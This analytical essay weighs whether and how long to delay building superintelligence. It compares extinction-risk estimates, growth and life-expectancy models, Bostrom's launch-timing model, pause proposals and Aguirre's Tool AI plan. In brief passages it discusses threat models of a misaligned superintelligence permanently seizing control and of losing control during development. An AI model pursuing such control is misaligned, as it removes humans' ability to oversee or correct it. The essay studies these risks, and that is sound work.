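Waiting is easier to justify when superintelligence is more dangerous. If p₀ is 50 percent and h is 0.1 percent a year, the risk has to fall only to about 47.4 percent over the fifty years to justify the wait. People who wait risk losing the chance of survival they would have had by building now, and the higher p₀ is, the smaller that chance. Two people can therefore agree about engineered viruses, nuclear war and the speed of safety research, yet disagree about waiting because one thinks superintelligence is far more dangerous.

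The formula counts only whether humanity survives, so it leaves out people who die of old age during the wait. It also allows only two building dates, now or a fixed later year. The next section covers models that drop these simplifications or let economic growth change the hazard.

### Natural dangers

The figure of 1 in 14,000 comes from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which bases it on how long humans have already survived. Nobody can measure how often humans go extinct, since it has never happened, and adding up the known hazards would miss the unknown ones.

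If the natural extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A rate of 1 in 14,000 per year would have given our species about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. Ruling out every rate that would have made this survival less than 10 percent likely lowers the upper bound to 1 in 87,000. The same test applied to the genus *Homo*, which has existed for two million years, lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

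Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of survivorship bias and found that it usually has little effect on this calculation. The bias could arise because only survivors can do the calculation. If creatures who study fossils take a long time to evolve, they will always find a long history behind them, however dangerous the world is. But suppose extinction typically came after 1,000 years, while the ability to do science typically took a million years to appear. The few species that developed science before going extinct would mostly do so very early, and would look back on about 1,000 years of history. A record of 200,000 years would still be strong evidence against such a high extinction rate.

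The exception is a model in which science always takes the same very long time to develop, so nobody can develop it early. In that model, survival up to that point gives no information about the hazard. The paper calls this model implausible because cultural and biological change nearly always involves some chance. The paper's bounds also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals and the typical lifespans of related species.

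If the natural extinction risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, a fifty-year wait is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from the machine in the example from 10 percent to just under 9.995 percent. Natural hazards are still a reason to build it at some point, if nothing else can remove them. They add up to a 10 percent chance of extinction after about 92,000 years at this rate, or after about 1,500 years at the strict bound of 1 in 14,000. Someone who thought superintelligence would always carry a 10 percent risk, and who wanted humanity to last for millions of years, should therefore accept that risk eventually. But Moravec's asteroids and viruses leave centuries to prepare, and very possibly tens of thousands of years, so the case for building early has to rest on dangers that people create.

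### Human-made dangers

The same method is almost useless for estimating those risks. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If we again rule out every rate that would have made survival less than 10 percent likely, the upper bound on the risk of extinction by nuclear war is about 2.8 percent a year, which is far too high to be useful. Weapons that nobody has built yet have no record at all. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) draws the same contrast between natural risks, which humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and new ones that it has no record of surviving. He reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 percent, on largely subjective grounds.

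The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the three people who calculated the natural bound, published much-quoted estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the total risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He estimated the risk at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined.

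The formula uses only the hazard from sources other than AI. Subtracting AI from the total leaves about 9 percent a century, or slightly under 0.1 percent a year. The second calculation above is therefore close to Ord's own view, if superintelligence would remove every other risk on his list.

But more than half of that 9 percent comes from two vague entries. Ord gave 1 in 30 to unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 to other human-made risks. Leaving room for dangers nobody has thought of is reasonable, but it is odd for the case for a particular remedy to depend on them. Without those two entries, the hazard is about 0.04 percent a year, and the machine's risk has to fall only to about 8.3 percent.

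Forecasters in a later tournament gave lower figures. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues asked two groups for the probability of human extinction by 2100. One group was experts on particular dangers, and the other was "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term questions, though nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. The median expert gave 6 percent overall and about 3 percent for AI, while the median superforecaster gave 1 percent overall and about 0.4 percent for AI. Subtracting these medians is a rough method, but it suggests a yearly risk from everything else of about 0.04 percent for the experts and 0.008 percent for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure is close to the strict bound on natural extinction. Part of the gap between these forecasts and Ord's is due to definitions, because he also counts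 a permanent collapse of civilisation.

| Yearly hazard from everything else | Basis | Other catastrophe within 50 years | Waiting pays if the machine's risk falls from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | Natural risks, from the survival of the genus *Homo* | 0.006% | 9.995% |
| 1 in 14,000 | Strict bound on natural risks | 0.36% | 9.7% |
| 0.04% | Experts in the forecasting tournament | 2.0% | 8.2% |
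| 0.1% | Close to Ord's estimates without AI | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| 0.2% | Invented, about twice Ord's | 9.5% | 0.5% |

An argument from astronomy suggests a much higher hazard. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports it as an objection by Kenzi Amodei. There are about 10²² stars within view but no sign that a civilisation has spread among them, so some step between a bare star and a space-colonising civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. If that step (the "Great Filter") lies in humanity's future, something probably destroys civilisations at about our stage. The cause is probably not a runaway superintelligence, because a machine that spread through space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. On this argument, Bostrom underrated the other dangers relative to AI.

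The argument depends on where the hard step, or filter, is. It could be the origin of life, in which case the empty sky is not evidence about the coming century. One participant in the reading group added that the known risks don't look deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which is some evidence that the filter is behind us. Another noted that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The argument is also a problem for those who want to rush to build superintelligence. If the filter is ahead and stops nearly every civilisation, it also stops nearly all those that hoped to build a protective superintelligence in time, and there is no obvious reason why humans would be quicker.

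A constant yearly risk is a poor model of human-made danger. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* argues that most existential risk comes from entering new conditions rather than staying in the present one, because most of the total risk is human-made and human-made risks are mostly transition risks. If a new kind of weapon with a one-off 5 percent risk arrives while people are waiting to build superintelligence, it adds about as much risk as fifty years at 0.1 percent a year. If the weapon is sixty years away, people can spend fifty years on safety research with almost no added risk and still have superintelligence first.

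Bostrom's low estimate of the risk from a ten-year delay assumed that technology would stay in its current state. A pause on superintelligence alone would let biotechnology keep advancing, so the hazard would rise during the pause. The argument for haste is strongest if other dangerous technologies will arrive soon and people can't slow them.

### Would the other dangers end?

The formula so far rests on the assumption that a successful superintelligence reduces every other risk to zero. Bostrom comes close to saying this in the 2014 book. He expects superintelligence to virtually eliminate existential risks from nature, and to reduce accidents because it would make fewer mistakes than people do. But he writes that wars and technology races would end "at least in scenarios where the superintelligence forms a singleton", his word for a single decision-maker at the top with no rival able to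 oppose it.

That qualification greatly limits the protection. Two hostile states, each with a superintelligence that obeyed it perfectly, could deflect asteroids and cure diseases, but they could still fight, and with much better weapons. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom lists among the likely early products of superintelligence weaponry "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". A government that expected its enemy to have such a weapon next year would have a reason to attack this year. So full protection seems to require either one dominant power or a firm agreement among several. A dominant power would also be dangerous, since it might serve only its creators, a failure Bostrom describes in the same paper.

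It is easy to put incomplete protection into the formula. Suppose that a hazard of r a year remains after superintelligence succeeds. Over any period longer than T, the part of this hazard common to both choices cancels out, and the condition for waiting becomes

p_T < 1 − (1 − p₀) × exp((h − r)T).

Only the part of the hazard that superintelligence removes, h − r, is a reason to build it sooner. If it removes half of a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the risk from the machine has to fall to about 7.7 percent to make the fifty-year wait worthwhile, compared with 5.4 percent if it removes the whole hazard. If it removes none, any improvement in safety makes waiting worthwhile. If it raises the yearly hazard from 0.1 to 0.15 percent, waiting is better even if the risk from the machine itself increases, as long as that risk stays below about 12.2 percent.

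Superintelligence could add to the other dangers by making them arrive sooner. Bostrom expected it to quickly develop almost any foreseeable technology, including molecular manufacturing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of technological progress packed into a decade. The original argument was that superintelligence should arrive before nanotechnology, but if progress were that fast, nanotechnology would follow very soon afterwards. That would still be the right order, and a capable and well-meaning superintelligence could manage the new weapons as it invented them. But if it merely answered questions for whoever owned it, people would have hardly any time to prepare for those weapons.

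Much of the added danger could come even earlier, while AI is improving but before anyone has a superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of war between great powers, and that AI systems skilled in hacking or virology, if they spread widely, would make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) focuses more on institutions. It argues that once AI matches every human expert, its owners can copy it into billions of artificial workers, and the resulting upheaval might bring down states. Governments would then have much less capacity to deal with superintelligence when it arrived.

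Both are forecasts, and better AI could also help governments detect attacks or make vaccines faster. But they suggest that "building now" carries an added risk, because people have to live through a period of powerful, widely available AI before superintelligence can protect them, and that period may itself be dangerous. If w is the chance of catastrophe during that period, the chance of surviving by building now is (1 − w)(1 − p₀). With w at 5 percent and p₀ at 10 percent, the chance is 85.5 percent, compared with 90 percent if the period carried no risk.

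People would still face the same danger after a delay, so it is a reason to wait only if waiting would reduce it. Fifty years of better biosecurity and calmer relations between the great powers probably would. But if only the last step to superintelligence were paused during that time, while increasingly capable AI spread through armies and laboratories, people might still face most of the danger without the protection superintelligence could provide.

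## How long to wait: models of growth, risk and individual lives

The comparison between building superintelligence now and building it fifty years from now assumed that the yearly risk from everything else stays constant. But progress changes that risk, because new technology creates dangers and greater wealth pays for protection against them. Whether faster progress makes humanity safer depends on which effect is stronger and on how long each dangerous period lasts.

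### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the point that stagnation isn't safe once a risky technology exists. A world that stopped all progress today would keep its nuclear weapons, and would run the risk of using them every year. Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the stage that technology has reached, so that it is h(A) at level A, and suppose technology advances at speed s. The chance of getting through all the stages is exp(−H), where

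H = ∫ h(A) / s dA.

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every stage, so it halves H. If a dangerous stage lasts a century at today's pace and the hazard is 0.2 percent a year, humanity has an 82 percent chance of surviving it. At twice the pace, the chance is 90 percent. The yearly risk may rise at first, because dangerous technology arrives sooner, but the total risk falls.

A faster pace reduces state risks but not transition risks. If haste makes each step riskier, perhaps because it leaves less time for testing, speed helps only up to a point. Suppose H is 0.2/s from the passing of time plus 0.05 × s from haste, with today's pace as s = 1. H is then lowest at twice today's pace, and at four times today's pace humanity is no safer than it is now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that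 rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

Their other reason for favouring growth is that rich societies will give up more for safety. Let γ measure how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. Rich people then lose little by consuming less, and they have more to lose by dying. In a simple version of the model, people consume a share x of their output A, spend the rest on safety, and face a hazard proportional to A^α × x^β. If they balance the last bit of consumption against the danger it adds, and the value they put on the future stays fixed, the hazard is proportional to

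A^(−(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)).

The hazard falls as output grows if γ is above 1 and β is above α, meaning that restraint lowers the danger more strongly than technology raises it. With α at 1 and both β and γ at 2, each doubling of output cuts the hazard by about a fifth, while consumption rises by about a quarter. In a society too poor to spend anything on safety, the hazard rises at first. In an early version of the paper that he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner called this phase a "time of perils". He also warned that people may be unable to avert an eventual catastrophe if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to safety research diminish quickly.

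The model's weakest point is the assumption that somebody chooses safety spending for the whole world. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft, Carl Shulman objected that countries, however rich, can spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. If he is right, growth lowers the risk only where rivalry doesn't determine this spending, and Good's competition claim undermines one of the better arguments for haste.

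Another participant in the same discussion asked why many of the graphs cover hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100 years. A society can't grow rich and then cautious if superintelligence arrives within two or three years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version is also about "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up all technologies alike. A rush to superintelligence brings one technology forward, possibly ahead of the research that would make it safe. So the model is a good argument against general stagnation but a much weaker one for building superintelligence early.

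### How much risk higher income is worth

The economist Charles Jones leaves out every danger except AI. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it whenever they like, keep the income they have gained and face no further risk. One more year of AI raises consumption by the growth rate g and brings a chance δ of losing everything. It is worth having as long as g is greater than δ × v, where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The best time to stop is therefore when

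v = g / δ,

which is 10 on these numbers.

Jones takes v to be about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, and how long they should continue depends on how fast it rises. If γ is 1, v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and by then there is a 33 percent chance that AI has killed everyone. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes four and a half years, and the total risk over that time is 4.4 percent. If γ is 3, people should stop after less than two and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start, because the threshold for stopping falls from 10 to 5 and v is already above that.

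When γ is 2, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 on the same scale and a year at infinite consumption is worth 7, so people should refuse any one-off risk above one in seven, even in exchange for unlimited wealth. The limit is lower if their incomes would have grown anyway.

Longer lives change the answer far more than higher incomes do. Suppose that AI also halves mortality, from 1 percent a year to half a percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In Jones's richer model, with γ at 2, the one-off risk that people should accept then rises from about 5 percent to about 30 percent. This is partly because more income adds little to the life of someone already rich, while a second century of life may be as good as the first. People would also be risking years of life to gain more of them, so if later years are not discounted, doubling everyone's lifespan would be worth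 a risk of up to 50 percent.

Jones's model can't test the survival claim, because it assumes that a world without further AI is perfectly safe. It also gives no reason to wait for safer AI, since the yearly risk never falls. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds growth from other sources and lets safety improve during a pause. A 2025 correction to its code revealed that some pause is best in cases the original results had missed, so even the answer to whether to pause at all can depend on details of the calculation. People might also pay to lower the risk, which Jones considers in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). If avoiding one death is worth $10 million, a figure commonly used in the United States, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US output per head.

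### A launch date for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the argument from longer lives to its limit. By "survival" he means that of individuals. Everybody now alive will otherwise die of ageing, disease or something else, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if left untreated. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when

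(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 percent. The prize does nearly all the work here. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

People can also launch later, when the machine is safer. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the chance afterwards (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of a launch today, and let that risk shrink at a continuous rate r. Expected years of life from a launch at time t are

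E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, this is 18.6 percent. If it removes 50 percent, it is 3.4 percent, because a short wait then buys a lot of safety. These are some of the resulting waits:

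| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table lists 14.3 years for the top right entry, an error that a reader found by recomputing it.) Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and also when it is very slow, because people die while safety barely improves.

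Some of these answers depend heavily on the assumptions. With a risk of 50 percent today and 1 percent yearly progress, the best choice in the table is to launch immediately. If people discount later years of life by 3 percent a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. It returns to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 4.4 years if people are in addition mildly averse to gambling with their lives. With 10 percent yearly progress, the same changes only move the wait between about 7 and 11 years. The advice is therefore least reliable when progress is slow, which is what a sceptic about alignment research is likely to expect.

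Bostrom's advice to go fast and then pause comes from a version of his model in which the speed of safety research changes. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems, and the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once AGI exists, they can test it and use it in their research. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, and by 25 percent over the next year. After that, progress slows to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and then to 2 percent. Pausing for the first 1.3 years after AGI exists cuts the risk almost in half, while five years of earlier research at 5 percent a year cuts it by less than a quarter.

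Suppose AGI is five years away, research until then removes 5 percent of the risk each year, and the risk today is 50 percent. The best pause after AGI arrives would then be 1.3 years. If people could also speed up the five years before AGI, the best choice would be to skip them entirely and take the same pause, launching 1.3 years from now instead of 6.3. If the risk today were 80 percent or more, the best choice would be to use the full five years and then pause for two to six more years.

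The model assumes the burst of progress. Engineers could plausibly learn most from the machine they are about to release, but nobody has measured the rates of progress, and the case for hurrying through the earlier years depends on them. The model also assumes that researchers can hold back a finished AGI while they study it, and that it causes no catastrophe in the laboratory.

Bostrom argues that the pause should be shorter if near-AGI systems spread bioweapons or provoke wars, because more people would die during the wait. An effective treatment for ageing would reduce deaths during the wait, and he thinks a launch in 50 years might then make sense. Where people can test the machine, he recommends basing the decision on the results instead of fixing a date, so that they launch if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In his examples, testing makes the average launch earlier in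 some cases and later in others, but it always improves the expected result.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they may not live to see a later one, and the poor have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best date earlier.

### Whose survival

Someone who cares only whether the species survives can use the same reasoning with a different cost of waiting. If h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the chance that humanity survives is highest when people launch once the machine's risk has fallen to h/(h + r). This is almost the same rule as the one for individuals. The difference is that in Bostrom's model a person faces one chance in 40 of dying each year, whereas the species faces perhaps one chance in 1,000 of extinction. With a risk of 20 percent today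 and 10 percent yearly progress, the waits are very different:

| Whose survival | Yearly danger of waiting | Launch when the machine's risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| The species, with a hazard close to Ord's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| The species, with the forecasting experts' hazard | 0.04% | 0.4% | 38 years |
| The species, with natural dangers only | 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 93 years |

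If research is slower and removes only 2 percent of the risk each year, the wait in the second row becomes about 71 years, and the risk at launch is 4.7 percent. Most people alive today would be dead by then. Bostrom's case for an early launch therefore doesn't apply to the species as a whole.

Considering all future generations usually leads to nearly the same advice as considering the species as a whole. Delay postpones whatever good superintelligence would bring, but if humanity could last a million years, a thirty-year delay is only 0.003 percent of that time. Bostrom recalls that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be right on this view if they lower existential risk.

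The views disagree more sharply about outcomes other than extinction. A nuclear war that killed four billion people might leave the species and its long future intact, but it would be a disaster for people now alive. A misaligned superintelligence might take control forever and let everybody live for centuries. That is an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, but it would add no deaths to a model of life expectancy. Bostrom notes that, because misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, a probability of misalignment as high as 100 percent could be acceptable under his assumptions.

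### Replies to Bostrom

Many of the replies criticized leaving future people out. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end, and that a count of healthy years misses this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, thought the assumption settled the answer in advance. He wrote that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the view as a whole. He considers it one part of a plausible ethics and worth working out separately, and he thinks it matches how governments behave better than concern for everyone who might ever live does.

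Habryka cited rules on nuclear waste and climate change, which look many decades ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on these problems than on the present population, and leave their successors large debts. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked the question in its plainest form did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

A further calculation in the discussion makes this dispute less important than it looks. One reader supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent risk today and 10 percent yearly progress, this lengthens the wait from 8 months to 11 years, lowers expected life from 1,120 years to 1,008, and reduces the risk at launch from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. Near the best date for individuals, more delay reduces their life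 expectancy only slightly and makes the species much safer. Even a fairly weak concern for the distant future is therefore enough for people to prefer waiting a decade, and the survey doesn't rule out that they have it.

The same reader noticed that average life expectancy doesn't distinguish between a risk that everyone dies and the certain killing of some people. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies has the same expected loss as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years, and hardly anybody would accept the second deal. Bostrom replied that the 97 percent limit shows only when life expectancy goes up, not what people should accept, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that the most striking number in the paper isn't a guide to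 how much risk to take.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks builders should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a condition that Bostrom's paper leaves out. Kulveit objected similarly to the surgery comparison, because a patient can refuse an operation. Bostrom answered that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but anyone who then made the choice for eight billion people would still need a reason for not asking them.

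Kulveit also predicted that people would cite the paper in support of acceleration, whatever its caveats. Within days, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, titled his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he added that a pause near the end might make sense. The paper says it does not endorse any particular policy, and warns that a badly run pause could shift development to less careful countries or let computing power accumulate, leading to a sudden jump later.

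Other critics argued that a superintelligence might give long lives only to the people who own it, or leave most people in conditions worse than death. The model includes neither possibility. Several readers asked why the model gives so little weight to extending life by other means, including preserving bodies or brains for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on these methods would justify a longer wait but thought it had been slow so far.

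### Danger before the launch

Bostrom's models place all the danger from AI at a single launch, while newer work spreads it over the whole period of development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, splits it into a state risk from running existing models and a transition risk from training stronger ones. A pause removes the risk from training but not from existing models, which stay in use. A pause just before the end of development also comes after much of the danger has passed, so it is less attractive in Gan's model than in Bostrom's.

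Gan considers the period between an AI that automates software engineering and one that beats top experts at virtually everything. He takes his scenario from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed and, in a worked example, gives a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control during it. If a regulator allows a delay of at most 12 months and a risk of roughly 1 percent a month, the final system's risk without protection would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The original 18 months plus the 12-month delay give 30 months, so the plan can work only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

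His preferred plan is to do the safety research first and then develop at the normal pace. The delay is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because computing power grows while the company waits. If it quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can develop at its original pace with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and can spend the rest on safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to keep both promises, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent, and customers lose about 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years.

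These figures are only as reliable as the judgments behind them. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. All the timing models require that number, and if the guess is wrong, a delay that looks useful in a model may not help.

They also need someone who can wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a rival needs 12 months to catch up with a leader who stops, so the leader can pause alone for about that long without being overtaken. Bostrom's 1.3-year pause is slightly longer, and the decades of waiting that would be best for the species are possible only if the rivals wait too.

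## Whether something less than superintelligence would do

Waiting to build superintelligence is less dangerous if people can reduce the other dangers in the meantime. If survival requires superintelligence, then nothing less can reduce them enough. That would be false if a substitute could keep the risk low for long enough, even if superintelligence would do better.

Suppose the yearly hazard from everything except AI is 0.1 percent, which is close to Ord's estimates. At that rate, humanity's chance of survival falls to one half after about 690 years. Treaties, vaccines and modest AI that halved the hazard would extend this to about 1,400 years, and measures that removed nine tenths of it would extend it to about 6,900. Such measures would also make it easier to justify delaying superintelligence. In the earlier example, a fifty-year wait was justified only if research cut the risk from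 superintelligence from 10 percent to about 5.4 percent. If nine tenths of the other hazard were removed, a cut to 9.5 percent would be enough.

How far the hazard can fall depends on its sources. Excluding Ord's two vague entries, engineered pandemics account for nearly all of it.

### Aguirre's proposal

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people can have almost everything they want from AI without building superintelligence. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He would forbid systems that match or exceed the best human experts in all three, at least until somebody can show that they are safe and humanity as a whole has decided to go ahead.

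A self-driving car lacks generality, a limited personal assistant lacks high intelligence, and a system that only answers questions lacks autonomy. Aguirre would let companies build all of these under ordinary liability, which requires a victim to show that somebody was at fault. The makers of a system that combined generality, high intelligence and autonomy would be liable for any harm it did, however careful they had been, and their executives could in some cases face criminal charges. He would also cap computation at 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it.

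Aguirre would instead build "Tool AI", which helps people do their work and stays under their control. It includes narrow systems that are superhuman at one task and general systems of about human ability. Larger systems could combine many such parts, with people able to follow what passes between them. No single part would be close to AGI, though the whole might be general and very capable. For tools that act by themselves, Aguirre wants a stated probability of failure and a justification for the number, as engineers require in other fields where failures kill people. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes that AI will make such proofs possible for much larger ones.

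Other authors have proposed similar designs. *AI as IA* (2025), an essay on using AI to augment human intellect, recalls Bostrom's idea of a "domain-specific" superintelligence, which would vastly surpass people in one field and be useless outside it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes "oracles" that answer questions without pursuing goals, a "Scientist AI" that explains observations without acting on the world, and "myopic" systems that aim only at immediate rewards. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that a non-agentic Scientist AI would bring the benefits for scientific discovery "without the existential risks". That claim is too strong, because a system with no goals of its own could still explain to someone how to make a weapon.

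If companies can choose between designs, the safer ones will not necessarily prevail. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that superhuman performance may not require an agent, but predicts that the most influential systems will be fully autonomous.

### Asteroids, nuclear war and pandemics

Asteroids are the easiest threat to handle without superintelligence. Astronomers have already found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Deflecting a much bigger object would take years of warning and a heavier spacecraft, but both are ordinary engineering problems. A large comet discovered only months before impact would be harder to deflect, and superintelligence might help. But the risk from natural impacts is so small that it is a poor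 reason to hurry to build superintelligence.

Preventing nuclear war may not require more intelligence. Governments know how to dismantle warheads, and they have cut the world's stock from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. They haven't gone further mostly because they distrust each other. Aguirre suggests that AI tools could help by modelling each side's incentives, finding bargains that leave both better off and mediating disputes. A superintelligence could presumably do this better, but leaders who reject good advice from diplomats might reject it from a machine too. It could guarantee peace only by forcing them to obey, which brings back the danger of a single dominant power.

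Engineered pandemics are a harder test because an attacker can choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, and in December Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine against it. Design took only a small part of that time. Most of it went on trials and manufacture, which a cleverer designer would shorten less than the design work. Good masks, cleaner indoor air and routine screening of sewage for unfamiliar genes would also help against a new virus. None of these needs advanced AI, but governments have to pay for them before an outbreak.

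Narrow AI can speed up the laboratory work. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4, according to Aguirre. On his estimate for GPT-4, that is about a five-millionth of his proposed cap. Newer general systems do more. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026, reports that AI is already accelerating scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. Useful medical research therefore doesn't have to wait for superintelligence, but these results don't show that present systems could contain an engineered pandemic, which would also require producing billions of doses before the disease spreads. Because the results come largely from general-purpose models, they also provide little evidence about whether narrow tools would be enough. OpenAI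 considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, recommends narrow tools wherever they are available, because a system is much easier to check when it has a bounded task, defined data and measurable results. But it warns that often no such tool will be available, because the data may not exist or the task may be too new. Both problems are likely with a novel pathogen. They are also likely with the unforeseen dangers that make up so much of Ord's total, because nobody can train a specialised tool against a threat that nobody has thought of. This is probably the best argument for general intelligence that doesn't involve a rival, although scientists and governments are general problem-solvers too, and they would have better tools than they have now.

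The tools can also add to the danger, since a system that understands viruses well enough to design vaccines may help somebody design a virus. Aguirre would therefore put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can remove their safeguards.

Teams of people and machines would keep human judgment in the work, and Good already expected such teams to achieve a great deal. "We don't need a server farm full of a million digital geniuses," Aguirre writes, since millions of talented people could do more with better tools. These teams would be slower than machines working alone, but for most of the dangers above, the delay matters less than it would in a war between machines.

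Raising human intelligence is slower still. A child conceived this year using genetic selection would not begin a research career until about 2050, so enhancement could help during a fifty-year wait but not a five-year one. Smarter people would not necessarily be more peaceful, and some would work on weapons. Aguirre says humanity has chosen not to bioengineer people, and he uses that restraint as a precedent for not building superintelligence.

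He admits that cures would come later under his plan, but argues that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". At the present death rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year wait, so his claim is true only if one counts future generations.

### Keeping AI below a ceiling

Aguirre's plan needs a limit that people can define and maintain. He concedes that improving any one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. For example, a programmer could repeatedly ask an oracle what to do next and have a simple program carry out each answer.

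Computation is easier to measure than autonomy, but it is an unreliable guide to capability. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, one that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in five years. A cap on training computation would have to fall a hundredfold to exclude the same system, and it would then also exclude many harmless tools.

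OpenAI has suggested measuring a model's predictions instead. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a text of N words, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal under which companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their systems. A model that always gives the right word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, is willing to work on shared measures.

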